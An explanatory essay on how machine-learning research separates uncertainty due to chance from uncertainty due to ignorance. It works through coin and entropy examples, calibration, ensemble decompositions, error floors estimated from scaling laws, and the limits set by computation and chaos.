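# Do capable AI systems mistake irreducible randomness for gaps they can close?

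## Chance and ignorance as two sources of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome depends on chance, or because whoever is predicting lacks knowledge that would settle the question. Nobody can reliably predict how a fair coin will land, however many coins they have tossed. Someone who doesn't know Swahili is equally unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but they could find the answer in a dictionary (it means head). Both examples come from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), an introduction for people who build learning systems.

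*Aleatoric uncertainty*, from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, is uncertainty due to chance. It remains no matter how much the predictor learns from the data available to it. *Epistemic uncertainty*, from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, is uncertainty due to the predictor's ignorance, and more data or a better model would reduce it. A prediction's total uncertainty is its whole spread, including both kinds. These definitions apply to any predictor, whether a person, a weather model, an image classifier or a language model. Whether capable AI systems distinguish the two kinds is an empirical question, and the ideas needed to test it are easiest to see with coins.

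### Two coins with the same prediction

A laboratory has two coins. It has tossed one millions of times and found it fair. Nobody has tossed the other, which may be bent and could land heads nearly always, nearly never, or anything in between. A sensible predictor gives heads a 50% chance on either coin. For the tested coin, 50% is the true chance of heads, while for the untested coin it reflects the lack of any reason to favour heads over tails. Hüllermeier and Waegeman work through this case and show that averaging over all possible biases loses this difference. The average is exactly one half, the same as for a coin known to be fair, so the final probability doesn't show whether the predictor knows the coin is fair or knows nothing about its bias.

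The difference reappears once the coins are tossed, because only the prediction for the untested coin has room to improve. Suppose each coin is tossed ten times and lands heads nine times. The prediction for the tested coin stays at 50%, since ten more tosses barely change an estimate based on millions. The prediction for the untested coin rises to 83%, if the predictor began by treating every bias as equally likely.

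To say how much room, one needs a unit. The usual measure is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For an event with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, 0.47 bits when one side has a 90% chance, and 1 bit at 50%, the most that an event with two outcomes can have.

Both coins therefore start with 1 bit of total uncertainty. For the tested coin, all of it is chance. For the untested coin, imagine that somebody reveals the exact bias just before the toss. If the coin turns out to land heads 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain; if it turns out to be fair, the whole bit remains. With equal weight on every bias from 0 to 1 (a *uniform prior*, in the language of statistics), the average of what remains is

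∫₀¹ H(p) dp = 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits.

No knowledge of the coin could remove those 0.72 bits, so they count as chance. Learning the coin's bias would remove the other 0.28 bits on average, so they count as ignorance.

If the untested coin then lands heads in five of ten flips, the prediction stays at 50% and the total uncertainty stays at 1 bit, but the part due to ignorance falls to about 0.06 bits, because a badly bent coin would rarely give such an even split.

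| What the predictor knows | Chance of heads | Total (bits) | Due to chance | Due to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing; every bias equally likely | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| The same coin, after 5 heads in 10 tosses | 50% | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| The same coin, after 50 heads in 100 tosses | 50% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The coin has two heads or two tails, equally likely | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

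The part due to chance grows from 0.72 to 0.99 bits although the coin has not changed. The early figure was an estimate, averaged over all the coins it might have been, many of them lopsided and so easier to predict. The tosses corrected that estimate. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) stress that machine learning measures of chance are also estimates, which can be badly off because the model's assumptions are wrong.

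The trick coin in the last row is a case of pure ignorance, because one toss reveals the result of every later toss. Even here, how to score the ignorance is debatable. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that a measure based on disagreement between the remaining possibilities puts ignorance at its maximum, while a measure based on how many possibilities remain puts it close to zero, since only two are left.

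### Where the distinction comes from

Probability has been used to measure both chance and belief since its beginnings in the late 1600s. The present terms, "aleatoric" for uncertainty from chance and "epistemic" for uncertainty from ignorance, came much later, from engineers who had to estimate the risks of large systems. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace them to, among other places, a 1996 special issue of the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*. That same year, Stephen Hora, writing about how to elicit probabilities from experts, with hazardous waste as the example, wrote that a quantity may be aleatoric in one study and epistemic in another, depending on the study's purpose.

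In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) gave structural engineers a working rule that an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller can see a way to reduce it, through more data or a refined model, and aleatoric otherwise. They also argued that the distinction matters even when nobody plans to collect more data, because ignorance about a shared factor makes events dependent. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 with the tested coin but 1 in 11 with the untested coin, because the untested coin might strongly favour heads, which would make such a run likely. Similarly, an engineer who treats the strengths of a building's beams as independent, when the real doubt is about the batch of steel they all came from, will badly underestimate the chance that many beams fail together.

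A single quantity often involves both kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain and improves as the records lengthen.

Many machine-learning researchers adopted the terms after work by Yarin Gal and colleagues in 2016 and 2017. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2021 survey in *Machine Learning* then divided ignorance into two kinds. A learner may have the wrong type of model, such as a straight line for a curved relationship, or it may have the right type but too little data to find the best version of it. More data fixes only the second problem, so the definition of epistemic uncertainty has to mention better models as well as more data.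 Researchers still dispute where the irreducible part begins. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which the standard measure classes all the uncertainty as epistemic, but no amount of training data reduces it.

### Why good calibration can hide ignorance

A natural way to check a forecaster is to test its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. If it is calibrated, 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability should happen. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, writes this condition as P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p, where h(X) is the probability the model gives for input X, and Y = 1 means that the event occurs.

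An ignorant forecaster can be perfectly calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning without looking out of the window is calibrated. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with coins of opposite bias. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two types of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the predictor cannot tell them apart. If it predicts a 50% chance of heads for every coin, it is perfectly calibrated, because half of all tosses come up heads. A predictor that could tell the coins apart would predict 90% or 10% and be just as well calibrated, but its uncertainty would be 0.47 bits per toss instead of 1.

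Ordinary calibration cannot distinguish chance from ignorance because it measures only averages over groups of cases. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) explains that a calibrated model may err on individual cases in a group it cannot tell apart, as long as the errors cancel. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Rubin figures, drawings that can look like a vase or two faces. One set of drawings is ambiguous, so half of all viewers would see a vase. Another set mixes clear vases with clear faces, but the classifier has had too few examples to learn the difference. The classifier gives 50% for every drawing in both sets, and ordinary calibration treats the sets alike.

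Predictions about several outcomes at once can distinguish chance from ignorance when predictions about a single outcome cannot. In an example from *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), one agent believes that a coin lands heads two times in three. Another believes that the coin has either two heads, with probability two thirds, or two tails. Both agents put the chance of tails on the next toss at one third. But the first agent puts the chance of ten tails in a row at 1 in 59,049, while the second still puts it at one third.

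Most learning systems output one probability at a time, so researchers usually look for ignorance by measuring disagreement within an ensemble, which is several models or several runs of one model. They might train ten networks on different random samples of the data, or from different random starting points. On the usual reading, given by Hoarau, epistemic uncertainty is high where the members disagree, and aleatoric uncertainty is high where the members' individual predictions are, on average, uncertain. In the case of the drawings, ten networks might all give "vase" a probability of about 50% for a truly ambiguous figure. For a clear figure of an unfamiliar type, five might give 99% and five 1%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, with an entropy of 1 bit. The cases differ in the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is 1 bit for the ambiguous figure and 0.08 bits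 for the unfamiliar one. The standard formula subtracts this average from the total, as in the coin example.

Agreement among an ensemble's members is weaker evidence than disagreement. Johnson and colleagues trained an ensemble on plenty of data from a pattern that its members could not fully fit. The members converged on the same wrong answer, and the reported uncertainty was low because it was based on how much they differed.

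### The two errors and how to look for them

A predictor that mistakes chance for ignorance wastes data, computing power or effort on a gap it cannot close. If it makes the opposite mistake and treats ignorance as chance, it stops learning while its predictions could still improve, and it overlooks the risk that one unknown will cause many failures at once.

A single forced guess may not reveal either error. A bet on heads is worth the same with the tested coin as with the untested one, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant the argument, common among Bayesian statisticians, that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that must decide at once. The source matters when the agent has other options, such as declining to answer or collecting more data. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025)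 object that most work on the reliability of language models measures only total uncertainty and has the model withhold its answer when that uncertainty is high. Their example is a user who asks for a post announcing a new postdoctoral position. The model can't know what length, tone or audience the user has in mind, but it could clear up much of that uncertainty by asking one question instead of withholding its answer.

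A system may also leave a gap open without having overlooked it. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a textbook page for engineering students, describes someone who has measured the width of a river at five points over a few kilometres. More measurements would reduce the uncertainty about the stretches in between, but they take time and money, and at some point it is better to stop measuring and work with a probability distribution. That point depends on the value of information, which is the rise in expected payoff from learning something before choosing.

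For these reasons, behaviour alone is poor evidence. An agent that keeps tossing a coin and recording the results may have mistaken chance for ignorance, or it may have correctly noticed that the coin could be biased. To tell which, an investigator has to start with the error floor, the lowest average error that any predictor with the same inputs and computing power could reach. The investigator then has to estimate how the system splits its own uncertainty into chance and ignorance, and check that estimate on cases where the right split is known from another source, since an ensemble with a shared blind spot would give a confident but false reading. After that, it makes sense to watch whether the system keeps tossing the coin.

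## Deciding what is irreducible for a given system

The lowest achievable error on the same outcome can differ between predictors. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a coin toss. Most people treat it as chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could call it correctly more than half the time. They conclude that the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on which experiments are available. So before saying that a system has mistaken chance for ignorance, an investigator has to specify what the system may observe, how much it may compute and what it may change.

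### A fair coin made from two bits

Suppose a machine draws two bits, u and v, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It outputs their *exclusive-or*, y, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| u | v | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A predictor that has only u can't do better than chance at predicting y, because y is 1 half the time whether u is 0 or 1. To this predictor, y looks like a fair coin, and a billion recorded pairs of u and y would only confirm this. The entropy of y is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric for this predictor. If the predictor also gets an instrument that reads v, the irreducible entropy drops to zero, although the machine works exactly as before. An instrument that misread v one time in ten would leave 0.47 bits, the same as for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

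A measurement like this is easy to overlook because, on its own, v predicts y no better than u does. An investigator who tested measurements one at a time and kept only those that correlated with y would discard v and conclude that y was random. A failed search for missing variables is therefore weak evidence that an outcome is due to chance.

### Four ways to reduce uncertainty

A predictor can reduce its uncertainty with more examples, better measurement, more computation or intervention. More examples bring it closer to its error floor. The other three can lower that floor, because they change the predictor's inputs, how much it can compute or how the outcome comes about.

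*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) describes a case where more examples help. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. The paper studies a widely used family of generators that includes the default in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. At each step, the generator multiplies a hidden number by a constant, adds another constant, keeps the remainder after division by a number m, and scrambles the digits before outputting part of the result. With m = 2¹⁶, there are over 500 million possible pairs of constants, and each output is one of 256 values, so a blind guess is right once in 256 tries. Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, were trained on about one million sequences, each with a different pair of constants. They could then predict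 new sequences, with constants not used in training, almost perfectly after seeing 128 numbers.

Giving the network more examples becomes impractical as the generator grows. The number of values it had to see in a sequence before reaching 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of m, from 128 at m = 2¹⁶ to 1,024 at m = 2²². If the trend continued to m = 2¹²⁸, the value for NumPy's generator, a network would need to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers.

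Pinball shows what better measurement can do. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, analyses a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Suppose the ball's path is uncertain by a small distance d when it reaches a disk of radius R. Two paths that far apart hit the curved edge at points whose slopes differ by an angle of at least d/R, and reflection doubles the difference. After the ball has travelled a distance L to the next disk, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce:

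dₙ ≥ 5ⁿ d₀.

Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can no longer predict where it will be by the fourth bounce, when the uncertainty exceeds 6 cm. An instrument a thousand times more precise postpones this to the eighth. Better measurement lowers the error floor here, but predicting each extra bounce requires five times more precision.

More computation can help even when the data and measurements stay the same. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested this with a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and trained a language model to predict the final row from the starting row, with h of the starting cells hidden. The hidden cells allow 2ʰ possible starting rows, which leaves h bits that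 no amount of computation can remove. The model's loss settled at h bits, but the computation this took grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues think the network may have been running every candidate row through the rule and discarding those that didn't fit. A model with less computing power would have stopped at a higher loss, and only seeing the hidden cells could have brought the loss below h bits.

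Intervening changes the process itself. Heninger observes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table instead of trying to predict its path among the disks. They catch it on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them.

### Randomness that exists only for limited predictors

Cryptographers design some pseudorandom generators so that their output passes every feasible test for randomness. Feasible here means that the test runs in *polynomial time*, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Finzi and colleagues use these generators to show why a definition of chance must include a limit on computation.

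Suppose a generator turns a random seed of 128 bits into a million bits of output. Someone with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, find the one that matches the start of the output, and predict the rest without error. By Shannon's measure the million bits contain only 128 bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues define a second measure, *time-bounded entropy*. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the program P* that minimises

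|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X with the program's help. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which corresponds to an error floor with the computing budget written into it. The length of P* is what they call *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a predictor with this budget can extract from the data.

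For a secure generator that stretches k random bits into n, the time-bounded entropy of the output provably lies between n − 2 − nε and n + c for every polynomial time limit. Here c is a constant, and ε is a negligibly small allowance for the predictor's advantage over guessing. Nearly all of the output therefore counts as chance, although a short program produced it. The epiplexity stays close to a constant, so there is almost nothing to learn. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

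Weaker generators fall between these extremes, and so do other simple programs. Finzi and colleagues ran three cellular automata for 48 steps on 64 cells. A language model soon predicted rule 15 perfectly, kept improving slowly on rule 54, and made no progress on rule 30, although all three rules are deterministic and about equally short. In another test with rule 54, they compared a network that jumped straight to the final row with one that wrote out the rows in between. The second did worse with little compute, but above a certain amount it suddenly did better, probably because it could then simulate the rule step by step. An investigator who estimated the irreducible uncertainty with less compute than that would have counted as random some uncertainty that a slightly larger system could remove.

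### Is all chance ignorance in disguise?

If better instruments or more computation can make some chance disappear, perhaps all of it would disappear for a good enough predictor. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force acting on it, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Dice and coins obey the laws of mechanics, and in classical physics so do the atoms whose motion causes noise in a sensor. On this view, "aleatoric" is a label for ignorance that people have stopped trying to reduce. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's rule comes close to accepting this, since it calls uncertainty aleatoric when the modeller sees no way to reduce it.

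Quantum physics provides the most direct example of irreducible randomness. On the standard interpretation, nothing fixes in advance when a radioactive atom will decay. Some other interpretations are deterministic, such as many-worlds, in which every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. But this doesn't help anyone predict what they will observe. Heninger points out that an observer would still have to work out which branch they will find themselves in, which he thinks is probably impossible even for a superintelligence.

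Chaos amplifies quantum effects, so a defender of Laplace can't dismiss them as too small to matter for coins or pinballs. If the pinball's starting position is uncertain by 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Heninger argues that preparing the ball more precisely can't help, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle a more exact position makes the velocity less exact, and the prediction then fails after a similar number of bounces. A fully quantum calculation gives the same result, because the wave that describes the ball spreads at the same rate as the classical uncertainty.

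The ceiling of twelve bounces comes from the quantum limit on the precision of the starting position, not from chaos alone. When errors grow at a fixed rate, a predictor with unlimited precision could always predict another bounce. *The Power of Intelligence* similarly lists finite instruments, numerical errors and neglected outside forces alongside thermal and quantum noise, and holds that only some of these uncertainties can be reduced. A reply to the pinball argument, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, stresses that chaos amplifies small differences and need not involve true randomness. It accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outwitting people. The atmosphere may be a harder case than pinball, because errors there may grow faster the smaller they are.

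AI Impacts adds an argument from thermodynamics. A predictor that could track single atoms could open a gate for the fast ones and close it to the slow ones, heating one side of a box and cooling the other without doing any work. The second law forbids this, so AI Impacts concludes that a predictor can't follow atoms in such detail. That conclusion is a little too strong. Since the work of Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, physicists have usually held that erasing the predictor's records takes energy, so the second law doesn't rule out such tracking.

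The dispute over whether the universe is deterministic matters less for a particular AI system than it may seem. A classifier that receives a small photograph can't measure atoms under any interpretation of quantum mechanics. The lowest error rate it can reach depends on the photograph and on how much computation it can use, and would be the same in a deterministic universe.

### How a follow-up question changes the label

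A photograph classifier has fixed inputs, but a chatbot can ask for more information. In *Position*, a conference paper on language-model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) discuss a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The date depends on the country, and more training data would not show which country the user means. Given the conversation so far, the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask, and since the reply may settle the date, the same uncertainty becomes epistemic. If it stops asking, any remaining uncertainty becomes aleatoric until the chatbot finds another useful question.

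A follow-up question can arguably reduce a chatbot's uncertainty within the same prediction problem. As Kirchhof and colleagues explain, a chatbot's possible inputs are all strings of text up to some length, which already include the longer conversation. Adding a column to a spreadsheet, by contrast, changes the kind of input the model receives, so it is reasonable to say there that one prediction problem has replaced another and no uncertainty has been reduced.

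Researchers have in fact given the same quantity opposite names. Hou and colleagues (2024) measured how much the uncertainty about an answer falls, on average, when someone clarifies the question:

H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, c)],

where x is the question, c a clarification and Y the answer. They called this aleatoric, because the ambiguity lies in the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that uncertainty which a clarification removes can't be irreducible.

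Researchers have a similar disagreement, with no conversation involved, about the error that remains when a straight-line model is fitted to curved data. Some call it aleatoric because it is irreducible for that type of model, and others call it epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions. They conclude that dividing uncertainty into these two kinds doesn't suit chatbots, though they think the division is still useful for training models and choosing which data to label.

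Their examples support the narrower conclusion that the labels have no fixed meaning until someone states which actions are allowed. Uncertainty about the missing country is aleatoric for a chatbot that must answer at once, but epistemic for one that may ask two questions. The straight-line error is epistemic if the definition allows for a better model and aleatoric otherwise. An investigator who settles these points in advance can still sort the uncertainty into two kinds.

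### Estimating the error floor

With the inputs, computing budget and allowed actions settled, the floor becomes a number that one can estimate. The usual measure of error is the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. For any model, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out, the expected loss splits exactly into two parts:

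loss = H(Y | X) + average divergence of the model from the true probabilities.

A model's expected log loss is the entropy of the outcome Y given the input X, written H(Y | X), plus a second part that is never negative. No model can therefore average less than H(Y | X) on fresh data. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A forecaster who says 90% has an average loss of 0.47 bits, the lowest possible. A forecaster who says 70% averages 0.64 bits, and better knowledge of the coin would remove the extra 0.17.

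The most reliable way to know the floor, meaning the lowest achievable loss, is to use synthetic data from a process you built. Finzi and colleagues used Markov chains with eight symbols, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. They gave a transformer the probabilities for what follows some symbols, and it had to infer the others from the sequence. They could calculate the floor, and the transformer reached it. It learned to use the given probabilities first and to infer the missing ones only later. Someone who didn't know the floor and stopped training early could have mistaken the higher loss for it.

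Knowing a process's entropy doesn't settle what is irreducible for a given system if the best prediction takes more computation than the system can do. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30, a cellular automaton, for eight steps. A transformer's loss reached the calculated entropy when it predicted the final row from the first, but stayed above the entropy when it had to predict the first row from the final one. A fair test needs a process whose best prediction the system can compute.

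**Repeated labels or outcomes.** With natural data, researchers can sometimes observe several outcomes for the same input. If 100 people label the same drawing and 70 see a vase, the best available prediction is a 70% chance of "vase", and the floor on average loss for that drawing is about 0.88 bits. Averaging over many drawings gives the floor for the whole set. The estimate tends to be too low when each drawing has few labels, and it is always zero when each has only one, because there is no second label that could differ from the first.

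Two labels per drawing are enough to estimate the lowest possible average squared error. If a fraction p of people would say "vase", that minimum is p(1 − p), and two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The minimum is therefore half the rate of disagreement. If pairs of people disagree on 20% of the drawings, no model can have an average squared error below 0.10.

The repetitions must vary everything that is missing from the predictor's input. In the exclusive-or example, someone who repeated the experiment while v stayed at 1 would find that u determines y, and would put the floor at zero. Labelers must also get only the input that the model gets. If they get the full photograph and the model gets a blurred copy, their agreement shows how clear the photograph is, and the floor for the model may be much higher than their disagreement suggests.

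**The constant in a scaling law.** A long passage of text almost never occurs twice with different continuations, so researchers usually estimate the floor for language by extrapolation. The loss of language models falls in a regular way as the models grow, and a common formula for this is

L = E + A/Nᵃ,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and E, A and a are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, fitted a version with an extra term for the amount of training text to more than 400 models. They put E at 1.69 *nats* per token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits and a token is a word or part of a word. This is as much uncertainty as a choice among 5.4 equally likely tokens.

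Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours in a published chart, and repeated the fit. They found E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, equivalent to 6.2 equally likely tokens. The original fit had gone wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. With the new constants and unlimited training text, the formula becomes L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348, which gives these losses in nats per token:

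| Parameters | Part that a larger model could remove | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.17 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.89 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 1.85 |

Each tenfold increase in size removes about 55% of the loss that remains above the floor, E, so a small change in E makes a large difference to how much a big model seems to have left to learn. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the old constants give a loss of 1.92 nats and the new ones 1.97, a difference of less than 3%. But the old constants put the reducible part of that loss at 0.23 nats and the new ones at 0.16.

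Better fitting doesn't fully solve the problem, because different curves can match the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. The most extreme of these curves gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of the spread came from poor optimisation, but even on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed 75-fold. The constants can compensate for one another, so a lower floor with a slower approach to it may look the same over the tested range. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a related effect in six models from the Pythia family, where leaving E out of the formula changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two. *Predicting Large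 Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the standard formula predicted the losses of larger runs poorly, and did worse the further it extrapolated.

The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same models of computer code and got a substantial floor from one and a floor near zero from the other. The paper favours the second, arguing that a long enough stretch of preceding text is unique and so leaves no uncertainty about what follows. This repeats the mistake of estimating entropy from a single label. Even if a passage is unique and has only one recorded continuation, its author could have continued it in other ways.

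The floor also depends on the kind of text. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted constant is about 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a language model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates the floor for web pages at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. At roughly four bytes per token, this would be about 1.3 nats per token, but the figure is not directly comparable with that of Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and tokens. A model with 9.7 billion parameters had a loss of 0.446 nats per byte on the same web pages. Between 25% and 42% of that loss is reducible, depending on where in the range the floor lies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this uncertainty about the floor the most important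 limitation of their results.

A loss that has stopped falling may still be above its irreducible minimum. When Tao and Barkeshli trained networks only on their larger pseudorandom number generators, with a modulus m of 2²⁰ or more, the loss barely moved in 75,000 steps. It fell when they started from a network trained on a smaller generator and mixed in a few of that generator's sequences. An investigator who saw only the flat curve would have had no reason to think the numbers were predictable.

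### When training loss falls below the floor

The floor limits the average loss on fresh data, but a model can go below it on its training data by memorising the outcomes. Suppose a model memorises twenty tosses of a fair coin and gives each recorded result a probability of 99%. Its training loss is 0.01 bits per toss, below the floor of 1 bit. If it treats those results as a pattern and is equally confident about new tosses, it will be wrong half the time and its average loss will be 3.3 bits, much worse than the 1 bit it would get by always assigning heads a probability of 50%.

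Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed how readily neural networks memorize noise. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced the labels with random ones. The photographs now held no information about the labels, so the floor was log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits per label, and no model could expect more than 10% accuracy on new cases. Standard image classifiers still learned to reproduce the random training labels perfectly, which required each network to store about 166,000 bits of noise in its parameters. Their accuracy on test images stayed at chance. A low training loss is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has found a real pattern.

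Memorisation can also give way to real learning as the training data grow. With few training sequences, Tao and Barkeshli's networks were more accurate early in those sequences, before they had seen enough numbers to work out the rule. With more training sequences, this early accuracy fell, while accuracy further along in new sequences rose.

The comparison with the floor therefore needs data that the model hasn't yet trained on. Finzi and colleagues note that the training loss is suitable during a single pass through a large body of text, because each batch is scored before the model trains on it. The training loss isn't suitable on later passes, when the model has already trained on the same text. For a similar reason, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took their test pages from an August 2026 web crawl. A model that had already seen the pages could score below the true floor and make the estimate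 too low.

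## Splitting a model's uncertainty into chance and ignorance

An error floor is an average over many cases, so it doesn't show how a system divides its uncertainty on a single case, which is where the system would mistake chance for ignorance. If a classifier gives "vase" a 50% chance, that number alone doesn't show how far it could move if the classifier knew more. Researchers estimate this from the disagreement between several models, the size of a model's errors in training, repeated outcomes for the same input, or a model's sensitivity to small changes in its parameters.

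### Disagreement within an ensemble

The most common method is the ensemble, which needs only ordinary training data. If N networks give the same input the predictions p₁ to p_N, with average p̄, then

total uncertainty = H(p̄),

aleatoric uncertainty = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)] / N,

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

With more than two classes, H(p) is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the classes.

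Two networks that both give heads a 50% chance have 1 bit of total uncertainty, all of it due to chance. If one gives heads a 95% chance and the other 5%, the total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits count as ignorance.

The difference between the total and the average entropy is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the choice of network. If someone picked a network at random and drew an outcome from its prediction, the outcome would give, on average, this many bits of information about which network they had picked. It gives none if both networks assign heads a probability of 50%, but if they assign 95% and 5%, a head favours the first network by 19 to 1.

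The same formulas work for any set of predictions, so researchers have looked for ways to get one with less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, the investigator leaves it on after training and runs the same input through the network a few dozen times, getting a slightly different prediction each time. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of such methods, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still treat separately trained networks as the gold standard. Separate networks can reach quite different solutions, while random variants of one network stay close to the solution it found.

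Small ensembles underestimate ignorance. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the epistemic part can't exceed the logarithm of the number of networks or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With two networks, the estimate can't exceed 1 bit, even for a choice among a thousand classes. The estimate is also too low on average. Suppose each network's probability of heads is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, to represent what is known about an untested coin. The correct epistemic part is 0.28 bits, but the average estimate is 0.15 bits with two networks and 0.25 with ten. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with the *jackknife*, though it can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. The jackknife recomputes the estimate with each network left out in turn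 and uses the changes to correct it.

### Variance instead of entropy

When the outcome is a number, researchers usually split the variance instead. By the law of total variance,

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

The average of the models' variances is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. Suppose two models forecast a river's level with means of 2.0 and 2.4 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The aleatoric variance is 0.01. Each mean lies 0.2 metres from their average, so the epistemic variance is 0.04, or 80% of the total.

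Entropy is awkward for continuous quantities because it has no fixed zero. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) notes that it can be negative and that it depends on how the quantity is expressed. The bell curve of each river forecast has an entropy of −1.3 bits with the level in metres and 5.4 bits with it in centimetres. The mutual information doesn't change with the units, but the total and the aleatoric part do, so the share of entropy due to chance has no meaning. Variances also change with the units, but their ratio stays the same.

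*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) observes that the variance split is incomplete when outcomes cluster around several values, because it uses only means and variances. Suppose one model is sure that a car approaching a junction will go straight on, and another gives left and right a 50% chance each. If left is −1, straight on is 0 and right is 1, both models have a mean of 0, so the epistemic variance is 0 even though the models contradict each other. The entropy split attributes 1 bit of the total 1.5 bits of uncertainty to ignorance.

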